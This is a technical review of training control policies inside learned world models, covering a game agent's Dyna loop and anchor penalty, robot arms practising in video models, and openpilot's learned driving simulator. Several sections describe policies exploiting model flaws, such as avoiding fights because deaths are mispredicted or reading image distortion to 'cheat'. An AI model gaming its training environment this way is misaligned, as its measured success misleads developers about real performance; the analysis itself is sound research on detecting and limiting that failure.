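The reward and the model's errors both pushed them in this direction. One version of the documentation from PufferAI, the game's publisher, lists default rewards of 3 for a tower, 0.006 per point of experience and −1 for a death. With these values, a death cancels the reward from about 167 points of experience. Halving the experience reward raises that to about 333 points, so the change that had helped most also doubled the penalty for a death relative to the reward for experience. Kieto's values may have differed, but halving the experience reward would have doubled the relative penalty in any case.

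The model also predicted too few hero deaths on both sides. An enemy's death is a kill, so fights in the model brought less reward from kills. This can reverse the choice between fighting and staying away, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fight produces a kill 60% of the time and the hero's own death 40% of the time. A kill leads to later rewards worth 0.8, a death carries a penalty of 1, and a hero who stays away collects experience worth 0.05. In the real game, fighting is worth 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, so it is the better choice. Now suppose a model produces only 42% of the deaths, as Kieto's retrained model did, and also gives twice the experience for staying away. Fighting is then worth 0.03 and staying away 0.10, so training steers the policy away from fights. Without the penalty for deaths, fighting in the model would be worth 0.20 and would again be better than staying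 away.

Kieto concludes that "model exploitation is invisible from inside the dream". The evidence supports this for what the study measured, but the study did not estimate the model's uncertainty. *RENEW* (2026), which repairs world models with preference labels, assumes that exploitation in practice concentrates where the model is most uncertain. In its maze experiments, an ensemble's uncertainty was high where the model's predictions were wrong. Disagreement between several versions of Kieto's model might therefore have revealed the collapse, unless they all shared the same error about fights.

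Despite these weak correlations, imagined episodes can be informative about real ones in other settings. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model to pick the test situations most likely to make a trained agent fail, then confirms the failures in a simulator. The lengths of imagined and real episodes had rank correlations of 0.74 on a parking task and 0.82 on a simulated driving task. However, the agent stays the same during such a test, while Kieto's policy kept adapting to the model and its mistakes.

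### Retraining the model on the policy's own games

Kieto's first remedy was a Dyna loop whose parts run at the same time instead of taking turns:

1. A collector plays the current policy in real games and stores the recordings.
2. The world model trains on the original recordings and on the policy's newest games.
3. A fleet of machines trains the policy by PPO in the model.
4. An evaluation service plays further real games to find out which version of the policy is best.

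The original model was accurate on its own training data and poor on the games that the policy went on to play. Kieto tested three versions of the model on real games by the final policy that none of them had seen. The health and position errors are averages after 200 ticks of open-loop prediction:

| Model | Hero position error (cells) | Hero health error | Tower health error | Share of predicted tower falls that were correct | Predicted falls for each real one |
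|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 22.8 | 127.5 | 87.0 | 28.6% | 1.79 |
| After the first round | 13.6 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 39.8% | 1.27 |
| After the continuous loop | 9.7 | 69.4 | 42.7 | 51.8% | 1.16 |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 28.5 | 104.9 | 48.8 | – | – |

The original model predicted health less accurately than simply assuming that no hero's or tower's health would change. It also predicted 79% too many tower falls, which could favour the policy by giving it imagined victories that it would not get in the real game. Retraining reduced the excess to 16%. However, the retrained model's error on tower health was only about an eighth lower than that of the no-change assumption, so it was still far from an accurate copy of the game.

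It helps that the policy collects the new data itself. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) explains that recordings of another agent can miss states that the policy is likely to visit because the model predicts high rewards there.

To measure how much the better model helped, Kieto froze the original and retrained models and trained the same policy in each, starting from the version that had won 53%. Kieto ran training twice in each model, with different random seeds and 40 updates per run. The policies trained in the original model won 294 of 600 real games (49.0%), and those trained in the retrained model won 349 of 600 (58.2%). The difference is 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 14.7.

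This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the world model differs. But two training runs per model are few, and an interval based on 600 games is weak evidence of how much a third run might have differed. The comparison also doesn't explain the 12 points between 58.2% and the final 70.2%. The full loop kept updating its model and its reference policy, ran for more updates, and used four times as many graphics processors. Kieto did not separate the effects of these differences.

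A similar loop on a physical robot gives some independent support. *Rollback* (2026) trains a two-armed robot by combining real attempts with a search through imagined ones, and keeps retraining its video world model on the real attempts. Freezing the model lowered success at tossing a ball into a bucket from 40.00% to 26.67%. It lowered success at pulling blocks from a tower from 69.33% to 64.67%, a difference of only 7 attempts in 150. In a third task, a tabletop version of curling, retraining cut the average error of the predicted images from 19.52 to 12.96 on the policy's own episodes. But the retrained model had already learned from those episodes, so its error on new ones could be higher. Kieto's comparison avoids this problem by using unseen games.

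### Holding the policy near a tested one

The second remedy, which Kieto calls an anchor, is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is an earlier policy that did well in real games, and a better version can replace it as training continues. The policy can still change a great deal over many updates, but at each stage it has to stay close to one that has been tested in real games.

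*Deep SPI* (2025) describes a small example of the policy-induced shift that such a penalty limits. In it, a policy that looks better in the model leads the agent into a part of the environment that the data hardly cover, and does worse than the policy it replaced. Dreamer 4's reference is a fixed imitation of human players, whereas Kieto's was itself trained in imagination and is chosen only for its record in real games.

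With the anchor and no penalty for deaths, the policy's win rate in games collected during training ranged from 45% to 67%. A check that Kieto had added to detect policy drift still missed one late dip. Kieto also compared ways of stopping the collapse, but ran each only once. The results table combines the anchor with the removal of the death penalty, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the frozen-model comparison, policies trained in the poor original model still won 49% of their games after 40 updates, so an accurate model wasn't necessary to prevent a collapse. A better model raised the win rate further.

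### Fidelity, one mechanic at a time

Kieto's final policy wins by spreading its heroes over the whole map, where they keep up the pressure while the creeps do most of the damage to towers. The shipped policy marches all five heroes down the middle lane and wins in about 2,200 ticks. Heroes under Kieto's policy are within eight cells of at least two teammates 9% of the time, compared with 54% under the shipped policy.

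To find out why, Kieto measured how well the retrained model reproduces each game mechanic. The model ran open-loop for 64 ticks alongside a real game, and Kieto compared events in the two, such as stuns (which briefly disable a hero), heals and deaths. A predicted event counts as correct if the same event happens to the same hero in the real game within four ticks. *Precision* is the share of predicted events that were correct, and *recall* is the share of real events that the model predicted.

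| Mechanic | Precision | Recall | Predicted events for each real one | The policy in real games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 33% | 35% | 1.06 | Takes 9.95 towers per game (shipped policy: 6.2) |
| Hero deaths | 47% | 20% | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill |
| Stuns | 2% | 0% | 0.17 | A stun precedes 7% of its kills (shipped policy: 26%) |
| Slows | 3% | 1% | 0.34 | Rarely sets up a kill |
| Heals | 3% | 3% | 0.91 | Each area heal reaches 0.13 allies (shipped policy: 0.83) |
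| Ability casts | 24% | 48% | 2.02 | Casts as often as the shipped policy, rarely in combination |

The tower figures are lower than in the earlier table because that comparison used windows of 128 ticks. The counts alone can mislead. The model produces 91% as many heals as the real game, but the precision shows that nearly all of them come at the wrong moment or for the wrong hero. Timing may matter less for towers than for stuns, which are useful only if teammates attack while the stun lasts. If sending creeps and heroes at a tower brings it down about as often in the model as in the real game, the model can reward that strategy correctly even when each tower falls at the wrong time. This may partly explain why a policy trained on 1,400-tick episodes transferred at all.

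In Kieto's interpretation, a policy trained in a model learns to use the game mechanics that the model represents well, never learns those it leaves out, and exploits those it distorts. The model's errors in hero positions fit this view. After 200 ticks, the positions are off by almost ten cells on average, more than the eight cells that Kieto uses to define a group, so the model would often be wrong about which heroes are close enough to fight together.

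The claim is still an inference from two sets of measurements, as Kieto acknowledges, and two observations don't fit its simplest form. First, the model produces twice as many ability casts as the real game, yet the policy casts no more often than the shipped one. Second, the policy from before the loop already played the same way. The loop improved the model's tower predictions considerably, but towers taken per game rose only from 9.30 to 9.95.

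The final policy's ratio of 3.3 deaths per kill is high because it gets few kills. This fits the missing stuns better than it fits Kieto's explanation, that heroes take risks the model makes look safe. Per tick, the policy gets only about a tenth as many kills as the shipped policy, and it loses heroes less than half as often. It loses 30.7 heroes in an average game of 5,634 ticks, while the shipped policy loses 30.0 in 2,200.

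The policy's style may also partly shape the model. The model keeps training on the policy's newest games, and a policy that seldom sets up a kill with a stun provides few examples of it. The recordings include the opponent's stuns too, which limits this effect. The rewards may also influence the style, since none of them directly favours teamwork. A policy trained with the same rewards in the real game would show how much of this style comes from the model.

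Kieto proposes improving the model's stuns and deaths, or removing those mechanics from the real game, to see whether the policy's teamwork changes accordingly. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) intervened on individual events, although they studied the ranking of plans instead of policy training. They replaced selected steps in imagined rollouts from several Atari world models with the real ones. Replacing only the steps around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error in the predicted return, while replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%. The imagined images around rewards and episode endings looked no worse than the rest. Correcting these events also improved the ranking of eight possible plans from the same state in every reliable test. This supports Kieto's view that a few kinds of event can matter more than average accuracy, but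 it doesn't show that a policy trained in a corrected model would play differently.

Liu and Tang also checked whether the missing events were merely late. In their deterministic models, at least 76% of the shortfall in recall remained even when they allowed events to differ in timing by up to eight steps. Kieto's limit of four ticks may exclude some events that come slightly too late, but the imagined games have only 17% as many stuns as the real ones, so most stuns are missing altogether.

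Other researchers have also begun to separate kinds of fidelity. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes how good a generated game looks, whether its mechanics are correct, and whether it keeps track of things over time. For models meant for training, it adds the return a policy earns in the original game. *StatePlay* (2026), a world model of the fighting game Street Fighter 3, uses two large AI models to judge from video whether a special attack hit or a player won. Kieto's model outputs numbers for each unit, so a program can count such events directly.

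### The cost of checking against reality

Kieto relied heavily on the real game for this result, using about 46,000 real games. The loop used 38,000 of them to choose between policies. The 46,000 games total roughly 0.2 billion ticks, compared with 0.5 billion imagined ones. The study therefore doesn't show that a world model reduces the amount of real experience needed, and there is little need to reduce it for this game. According to Suarez, the game runs at over a million steps per second on one processor core, and PPO can train directly on games of this kind at 300,000 steps per second or more. On a robot, needing 46,000 real trials would defeat the purpose of using a model.

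Kieto suggests that most of the selection games were unnecessary. Since kills and deaths follow the win rate closely, counting them over a few games per update might reveal a collapse early. But the correlations come from policies that failed by avoiding fights, and a policy that failed in another way could keep both counts high.

The project cost about $700 in computing, including failed attempts, and the loop reached its best policy about four hours after it started. A single author did the work, tested against one opponent and ran each version of the loop only once. Two technical failures also affected the experiments. Most of the machines training the world model ran out of memory early, and the collector stopped for two hours when a disk filled up. Kieto has published the code, the logs and every evaluated policy, so others can repeat the loop with new seeds or test the policies against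 a different opponent.

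## Robot arms trained inside video models

Kieto's policies played about 46,000 real games, far more attempts than a robot arm could reasonably make. Several groups have therefore trained arms inside video models, large networks that generate the camera images a robot's commands would lead to. The images look convincing but often show a task succeeding when the commanded movement would have failed, so a policy trained on them can get worse.

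### Pushing a cube into a dustpan

The policies in this section are vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. They start by imitating recordings of people who steer the robot by remote control. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, then improve such a policy by practice in a video model. One of their instructions is "Push the cube into the dustpan", for a single arm with one fixed camera. The cube starts in a different place each time, and the arm tends to push it crookedly. Training goes as follows:

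1. Record about 50 successful attempts and 50 failures, mainly near misses, some by remote control and some with the policy in charge.
2. Fine-tune the policy on the successes and the video model on all the recordings.
3. Give the policy the first image of a recording. It outputs 24 commands, each consisting of a gripper pose and whether the gripper is open or closed.
4. Let the video model generate the next 24 frames from these commands, and pass them to the policy in place of camera images. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attempt ends.
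5. Let a learned judge score the attempt as a success or a failure.
6. Compare eight imagined attempts, and make the commands in the successful ones more likely.
7. Run the new policy on the real arm, add the recordings to the dataset, retrain the video model, and repeat from step 3.

Step 6 compares the attempts using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If three of the eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to update the policy. If one of the three successes is false, the update makes the policy more likely to choose a push that misses the dustpan. If the video model shows every attempt succeeding, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing.

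Nobody has to reset the cube between attempts when a policy practices inside a video model, but the practice is slow compared with computer games. The model takes about six seconds to generate a batch of 24-frame clips on a high-end server, and one training session takes 25 to 35 hours.

### Videos that don't follow the commands

*Action following* is how accurately a generated video shows what the given commands would really do. It is weak in many video models because most of the robot recordings they are trained on are demonstrations, which usually succeed. A gripper that approaches a cup in these recordings nearly always lifts it, so a model can predict them well while making little use of the exact command. When a policy in training makes a small mistake, such as closing the gripper a centimetre to one side, the model may still generate a video of the cup being lifted.

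*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated task in which a robot has to pick up a container and empty it. When the robot followed a policy's commands in the simulator, the container stayed on the table with its contents inside. Given the same starting point and commands, the video model generated a robot lifting the container and pouring. A policy trained on this video would learn that its failed grasp works.

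In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted how often their video model showed a success where the real robot had failed. They replayed 50 short stretches of real robot recordings in the model, all involving contact with objects. The robot had failed in 20 of them and succeeded in 30. When fine-tuned on expert demonstrations alone, the model turned 11 of the failures into successes. After further training on recordings of the policy's own attempts, it turned only 1 failure into a success, but the number of real successes it turned into failures rose from 2 to 4.

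Near misses seem to be especially useful training data. When Liu and colleagues included them, the outcome in the generated video matched the real outcome in 90% of attempts at a real task, compared with 54% without them. A recording in which the gripper closes just beside the cup looks almost the same as a success, so the model has to use the exact command to predict the outcome.

### Measuring the gripper's path

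Chen and colleagues built WorldEcho to test how far a generated movement departs from the commanded one, which counting successes and failures doesn't show. The test uses a hand-written simulator of two-armed robots and has 1,750 command sequences for 50 tasks. Some sequences repeat an expert's demonstration, while others replay an expert's commands from a different starting situation or change them slightly. The rest come from a trained policy or sample the full range of movements the arms can make. The simulator carries out every sequence, including those that fail, so each generated video has a correct counterpart.

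A separate network estimates the position p and orientation of each gripper in every frame of both videos. On the simulator's own videos, this network is off by an average of 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees. The distance between a generated frame and a correct one is

d = √(w_p² ‖p̂ − p‖² + w_R² θ²),

where p̂ is the gripper's position in the generated frame, θ is the angle between the two orientations, and w_p and w_R set the weight of each part. An alignment step pairs up the frames so that a video that runs slightly late doesn't count as wrong, and the error is the average distance over the pairs. Chen and colleagues also check each video for blurred, broken or missing arms and similar faults. A video that fails the check gets a fixed error of 0.3.

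Six existing video models were fine-tuned on expert demonstrations and then tested. Commands that differed from the demonstrations raised the combined error of every model, by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. The grippers' paths became less accurate, and the share of videos that failed the visual check rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Fine-tuning the models on a wider range of commands instead lowered the overall error of all six.

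The combined error depends heavily on the fixed penalty. With the wider training data, Cosmos-Predict2.5, one of the six, followed the commanded path most closely, with an error of 0.013, but 11% of its videos failed the visual check, which raised its combined error to 0.045. DreamDojo, another of the six, followed the path less closely (0.015) but had a lower combined error of 0.024.

WorldEcho also measures only the gripper. If the gripper closes beside a cup and rises, its path is the same whether or not the cup comes with it. A model could therefore do well on this test and still generate false successes, so counts like those in *VLAW* remain necessary.

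Chen and colleagues' own model, WorldSync, adds two training terms to the wider data. One trains a small extra network to predict the grippers' movements from the video model's internal features, which pushes the video model to represent those movements. The other uses pairs of recordings that start from the same image but continue with different commands, A and B:

L = ‖Δ_model − Δ_real‖²

Δ_model is the difference between the model's two predictions, and Δ_real is the difference between the two real videos. A model that ignores the commands makes the same prediction twice, so its Δ_model is zero and the loss is large. In a comparison on ten tasks, the wider data lowered the path error from 0.031 to 0.020, and the two terms together lowered it to 0.014. On the full test, WorldSync's combined error was 0.0234, nearly the same as DreamDojo's 0.0237.

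### Judging success from generated images

In a simulator or a game, a program can check whether the task is complete. A video model produces only images, so another network has to judge them. Guo and colleagues gave a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, a video of each attempt and asked whether the robot had carried out the instruction. In a sample that people had labelled, its direct "yes" or "no" answers accepted 8 of the 18 failed attempts, so about a third of the 23 attempts it accepted were failures. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes.

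Liu and colleagues build the judge into the video model instead. A small network predicts a score from the model's latent states, and a score above 0.9 counts as success. They train it together with the video model, which also improves the videos. Without the judge, the share of videos with the correct outcome fell by 24 and 20 points on two simulated tasks and by 10 points on a real one. On the real task, the built-in judge matched the true outcome in 94% of attempts, compared with 84% for Qwen3-VL. The choice of judge made less difference to the trained policy. On the two simulated tasks, policies trained with the built-in judge succeeded in 97.9% and 91.9% of attempts, while those trained with a vision-language model as judge succeeded in 93.9% and 88.0%.

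A judge that sees only the generated images can't correct for a video model that follows commands poorly. If the model generates a cup on the plate, "success" is the right label for that video, even if the same commands would have left the real cup on the table. Catching this error requires comparing the video with the commands.

### Retraining the video model and the policy in turn

Retraining the video model on the policy's new attempts makes the procedure a Dyna loop, which counters policy-induced shift. Liu and colleagues went through two rounds on two real tasks and tested each policy in 30 attempts per task:

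| Task | Before practice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the plate | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 15 of 30 (50.0%) |
| Push the cube into the dustpan | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |

Liu and colleagues report total improvements of 36.7% on the cup task and 26.6% on the cube task, measured in percentage points. Success on the cup task nearly quadrupled and success on the cube task doubled, but both policies still failed about half the time.

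After the first round, the policy for the cube task showed model exploitation by moving the gripper in front of the cube, a movement whose consequences the first video model predicted badly. The second video model's training data included recordings of the policy's real attempts, and the policy trained in that model pushed the cube more precisely.

Liu and colleagues did not compare their loop with one that keeps the video model frozen. The nearest substitute is a comparison of the two rounds. Both start from the same imitation-trained policy and pretrained video model, so the main difference is the recordings added for the second. In that round, each task had four more successes in 30 attempts than in the first, which could easily be chance.

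On six tasks in the LIBERO simulator, one round raised the average success rate from 82.9% to 95.7%, over 500 attempts per task. Policies trained directly in the simulator reached about 98.6% on the wider task sets from which the six came. Liu and colleagues left out LIBERO's longer tasks because the generated videos become too blurred after about 300 frames. WoVR, another system from 2026, addresses this by starting imagined rollouts from key frames partway through a task, much as MBPO's branched rollouts start from recorded states. The policy can then practise the final placement of a cup without the video model having to generate the long approach first. WoVR also retrains its video model as the policy changes, but Liu and colleagues note that it relies on a separate judge.

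*VLAW* offers a better test of what imagined practice adds, because it includes a comparison policy that learns from the same number of real attempts without a video model. Guo and colleagues started from π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and fine-tuned it on 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts per kind of task. These attempts retrained the video model, which then generated 500 imagined attempts per kind. The policy learned by imitating the successful attempts, both real and imagined. The comparison policy imitated only real successes. Guo and colleagues then tested each of these policies in 50 attempts per kind of task:

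| Task | Starting policy | Real successes only, two rounds | Real and imagined successes, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 62% | 88% | 92% |
| Erase marks from a whiteboard | 46% | 76% | 86% |
| Open a book | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Scoop snacks into a bowl | 44% | 74% | 92% |
| Draw a circle | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

The average rose by 40.8 percentage points by these figures, although the paper's abstract gives 39.2. Real attempts alone account for 29.2 of the 40.8 points, and imagined attempts add the other 11.6. With 250 test attempts per policy, the 95% interval for that added gain is about 5 to 18 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. The imagined attempts helped most with scooping and drawing, and added only four points each for blocks and books.

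Guo and colleagues also show that imitating successes approximates training with a reference-policy penalty. With such a penalty, the best new policy is

π*(a|o) ∝ π_ref(a|o) exp(A(o, a)/β),

where o is what the policy observes, π_ref is the old policy, A measures how much better action a is than the old policy's average, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old policy chooses a certain grip 10% of the time and another grip the rest of the time. If A/β is 2 for the first grip and 0 for the second, the new policy chooses the first grip 45% of the time. A grip that the old policy never uses stays at zero. The method therefore gives the policy less scope to exploit strange errors in the video model than a free search would, but the policy still copies any false success that passes the judge.

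*VLAW* doesn't test the policy with a frozen video model either. Its evidence for retraining the video model is the drop from 11 false successes to 1, which measures the model's predictions rather than the policy's performance. The *Rollback* experiments did freeze the model, but performance clearly dropped on only one of two tasks.

### A loop that made the policy worse

Chen and colleagues reproduced the *VLAW* procedure with a different policy, in a simulated task where a robot has to turn a sign with a QR code. The success rate, measured over 100 attempts each time, fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. Regular retraining of both the video model and the policy did not prevent this collapse.

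Some of the imagined videos showed distorted arms or vanishing grippers, and others looked right but did not follow the commands. The method then adds two filters. The first is a learned judge that removes attempts with too little progress towards the goal. The second compares how the grippers turn in the video with how the commands would turn them. It also includes a term for the distance between where the gripper closes and where an expert's gripper closes. This term has a negative sign, so a larger distance makes an attempt easier to accept, which seems odd for a filter meant to remove bad data.

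Chen and colleagues used the filters on the container task, with WorldSync and with Ctrl-World, the video model from *VLAW*, trained on expert demonstrations. Of 3,000 imagined attempts in the first round, 553 from WorldSync and 452 from Ctrl-World passed both filters. Over two rounds, the policy's success rate rose from 52% to 65% with WorldSync and from 52% to 57% with Ctrl-World. Each policy had 100 test attempts, so the difference between 65% and 57% could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show that the filters prevent a collapse, because the collapse occurred on the QR-code task, where Chen and colleagues report no filtered run.

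They also trained policies for four real tasks on three robots, with the same filters for both video models, and tested each policy in 25 attempts:

| Task | Rounds | Starting policy | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 2 | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Pack and tape a box | 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Move bread from a toaster | 1 | 76% | 84% | 96% |
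| Put pens in a holder | 1 | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Any single row could be misleading, because five extra successes in 25 attempts could easily be luck. Across all rows, the starting policies succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts, those trained in Ctrl-World in 61 and those trained in WorldSync in 78. These totals support the claim that a video model that follows commands better also trains better policies. They don't show which of WorldSync's features is responsible, since it differs from Ctrl-World in architecture, training data and loss.

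### Imagined mistakes with a known way back

In *XPACE*, Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026) at the robotics division of the carmaker XPENG generate short examples of a humanoid robot making a mistake and correcting it, rather than long imagined attempts. The examples include corrections because a policy that only imitates successful demonstrations has little experience of recovering from mistakes.

They pick a moment in an expert recording and take the arm that moves more. Let p be the position of its hand at that moment. The hand moves away from p in a straight line for k frames, where k is 8 or 16, and returns along the same line:

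position at frame j = p + μ d(j) v, with d(j) = j up to frame k, and 2k − j after that.

Here v is the direction and μ is the distance per frame. The video model generates only these 2k frames, and the rest of the video is the original recording. The training example starts at the furthest point of the detour, so the policy learns the way back and what the expert did next, but doesn't learn to make the mistake.

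This design limits the damage from weak action following. The researchers prescribe the return movement, so the commands that the policy imitates lead back to p even if the generated images are imperfect. A filter also requires the frame at the end of the return to look more like the original moment than the frame at the furthest point does, and to be similar enough to join the rest of the recording smoothly. However, the examples cover only mistakes that can be undone by moving the hand back, which excludes dropping a cup or knocking over a bottle.

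The researchers fine-tuned a policy on a mixture in which 8% of the data came from these recovery examples. In 20 attempts per task, success rose from 80% to 90% at putting a banana in a basket, from 50% to 95% at pouring water, and from 55% to 75% at handing over a can of cola. The average rose from 61.7% to 86.7%, with pouring accounting for 9 of the 15 extra successes. The video model stayed fixed during this fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't test the effect of retraining it. As *XPACE* acknowledges, the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the recovery examples from that of the extra training. Including a policy fine-tuned for equally long without those examples would have separated the two effects.

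### Fourteen tasks and one or two rounds

The four studies tested policies on 14 kinds of real task, with 20 to 50 attempts for each main result. With 15 successes in 25 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The developers also chose the tasks and the rival methods, and mostly judged success themselves. Some criteria leave room for judgement, such as whether a drawn circle is "visually complete". Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing their milestones for the banana and pouring tasks before testing. No independent group has yet repeated any of the four real-robot results.

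None of the studies followed a policy on a real robot for more than two rounds of practice. A robot policy that improves for one or two rounds may still collapse later, as Kieto's policies did when trained without a reference-policy penalty.

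## openpilot: a driving policy trained in a learned simulator and shipped to drivers

The robot-arm studies tested each policy in a few dozen attempts, whereas the driving software openpilot runs in thousands of private cars. Its developer, comma.ai, has trained the driving policy in a video model since March 2026. The company sells a $999 device with three cameras that owners mount on the windscreen. Dnistran explains in *The Fisker Ocean May Finally Get Hands-Free Driving* that the device plugs into the car's internal network and takes over steering, acceleration and braking. The driver has to stay alert and ready to take control.

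In its release notes, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai says that, to its knowledge, this version is the first robotics agent shipped to real users that was "fully trained in a learned simulation". An unofficial technical summary, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates the release to 17 March. "Fully" means that a world model supplies both the images the policy sees during training and the actions it learns to copy. comma.ai still trains a separate vision network off-policy, on driving the policy did not produce.

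### Ten centimetres off centre

Behaviour cloning, the obvious way to use millions of miles of recorded driving, fails because it does not teach the policy to correct its position in the lane. The policy learns to predict the path a person would take. In a thought experiment from comma.ai, a person driving along the centre of a straight lane will most likely carry on straight ahead. If the car is 10 centimetres off centre, the most likely path is still straight ahead. A policy that copies the most likely path therefore does not learn to steer back, and more recordings of the same kind would not change this.

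Suppose wind and steering errors push the car sideways by about 5 centimetres each second, in a random direction. If the policy never corrects, the car is typically 50 centimetres off after 100 seconds. If it removes half of its offset every second, the offset stays at around 6 centimetres. In comma.ai's simulation, a cloned policy mostly predicted the human path correctly but still did not stay on it, and realistic disturbances made the drift much worse.

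The policy therefore has to practise from the positions its own mistakes lead to. It does this in a simulator because practising on public roads would be costly and impractical, as comma.ai's autonomy team points out in the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025).

### Reading the path from a warped image

The first simulator, which was not a learned model, distorted each frame of a recorded video to show roughly what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. During training, random disturbances made the simulated car drift, and the policy learned to predict the path back to where the human had driven.

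The policies did well in this simulator but failed on the road. The simulator distorted the frame whenever the simulated car was off the human's path, and the size and direction of the distortion showed how far off the car was and on which side. Reading the distortion was easier than working out from the scene where a person would drive, so the policies learned to rely on the distortion. Real camera images have no such distortion, so on the road the policies always predicted that they were already on the ideal path and never corrected a mistake.

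This is model exploitation, although the simulator was hand-written and there was no reward. The policy had a low prediction error in the simulator because of the simulator's flaws.

A later version estimated the distance to every point in the image and re-projected the scene from the new camera position. It still had to invent anything the original camera had not seen, and it handled reflections badly, which mattered most at night. Other cars followed their recorded paths even if the simulated car swerved towards them. To limit the visible faults, the developers usually kept the simulated car within 4 metres of its recorded position. According to the companion post, some faults still varied with distance from that position, so policies could still exploit them.

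The developers' remedy was to limit the information that reaches the policy:

1. Train a vision network on undistorted recordings to predict the human path, with a penalty on the amount of information in its output.
2. Freeze the part of the network that produces this output.
3. Train a separate policy network in the simulator, with the frozen output in place of the images.

In the usual form of such a penalty, each output number is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and its cost is the KL divergence from a standard bell curve:

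½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, but the number then carries no information. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.3. Encoding the position of a bend improves the network's path prediction enough to outweigh this penalty. Training removes signs of distortion because they don't help the network predict paths in undistorted recordings.

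Schäfer, comma.ai's head of autonomy, writes in *Autonomy* that the first policy trained this way shipped as an option in March 2021 and became the default for steering in July 2022. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) set the limit at about 700 bits, compared with about 786,000 bits for a single uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels.

Limiting the information a policy receives may remove something it needs, as may hiding the world model's memory from the Doom controller. The vision network learns what is relevant from ordinary recordings, so it could discard a detail that rarely affects the path, such as an object lying on the road. The limit also did not end the problem for comma.ai, whose developers write that each attempt to improve the policy risked more cheating.

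### A simulator that knows where the drive ends

The learned simulator in version 0.11 is a diffusion transformer with 2 billion parameters. It learned from 2.5 million minutes of video from customers' cars, or about 42,000 hours, roughly 16 times as much as Dreamer 4 had for Minecraft. A separate network first compresses each pair of camera images, one wide and one narrow, to a twelfth of its original size. Training then works as follows:

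1. Take two seconds of a recorded drive as a starting point, and one second from later in the same drive as a *future anchor*.
2. Let a recent copy of the policy choose the steering and acceleration, and disturb them with noise such as a delayed steering response.
3. Let the world model generate the next frame from the resulting movement, along with a plan for getting from the car's present position to the anchor.
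4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to seven seconds, at five frames per second.
5. Train the policy to predict the planned actions in the situations it has just been through.

The developers call this "near on-policy" because the copy that drives is slightly older than the policy in training. The policy learns to imitate the world model's plan, much as a cloned policy imitates a person, but in states that result from its own driving. Dreamer's policy is instead trained to maximise a predicted reward.

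The anchor makes the plan useful. The world model learned from human driving, so without information about where the drive leads, it would have the same weakness as a cloned policy. To show this, the autonomy team commanded a deviation of half a metre to the left and then let the model continue by itself. The anchored model's images and plans converged on the recorded position. The anchor also limits policy-induced shift, because each rollout has to end where a person drove.

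However, the anchor gives the world model information that the policy lacks. In some of the team's simulated drives, the car changes lanes or a traffic light turns green because the anchor frames require it. The plan may then include a lane change before anything visible explains it. *LEAD* (2025) examined a similar mismatch in CARLA, a hand-written driving simulator. The expert that generated the training data could see things hidden from the learner, which significantly reduced the learner's performance.

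Like the robot-arm models, Goff and colleagues' world model did not follow actions fully, and the simulated car carried out only part of a commanded deviation. For version 0.11, the developers added classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without its conditioning inputs and exaggerates the difference. They then commanded sideways movements and changes of speed, and used another network to estimate how the simulated car had moved. Guidance brought the movements significantly closer to the commands.

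### Tests in simulation and on the road

Goff and colleagues trained policies in both the re-projection simulator and the learned one. They tested them in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator in which each decision affects what the policy sees next, and collected road data from 500 users. Policies from both simulators learned to drive. MetaDrive is a useful check because it doesn't share the faults of either training simulator, so a policy that had only learned to rely on their distortions would probably fail there.

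The company introduced the learned simulator in two stages. *openpilot 0.10* describes the first, in 2025, when the world model supplied the plans but the images still came from re-projection. In version 0.11, the world model supplies both the plans and the images. The main practical gain is in speed control. The old simulator could show only small changes in the car's forward motion, so the policy had little practice speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed and did not reliably keep one on highways. The developers started the new policy at several speeds on an empty simulated highway, including from a standstill, and report that it settles on a suitable speed much more confidently.

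For speed control, drivers can choose "Experimental" mode, which uses the learned policy, or "Chill" mode, which uses a conventional system that follows the car ahead. The developers found that, in cars that support Experimental mode, drivers used it for a larger share of their driving with version 0.11 than with any earlier version. Users of the nightly test builds now prefer Experimental mode to Chill mode. However, these users volunteered for unfinished software, and the mode they prefer may not be the safer one.

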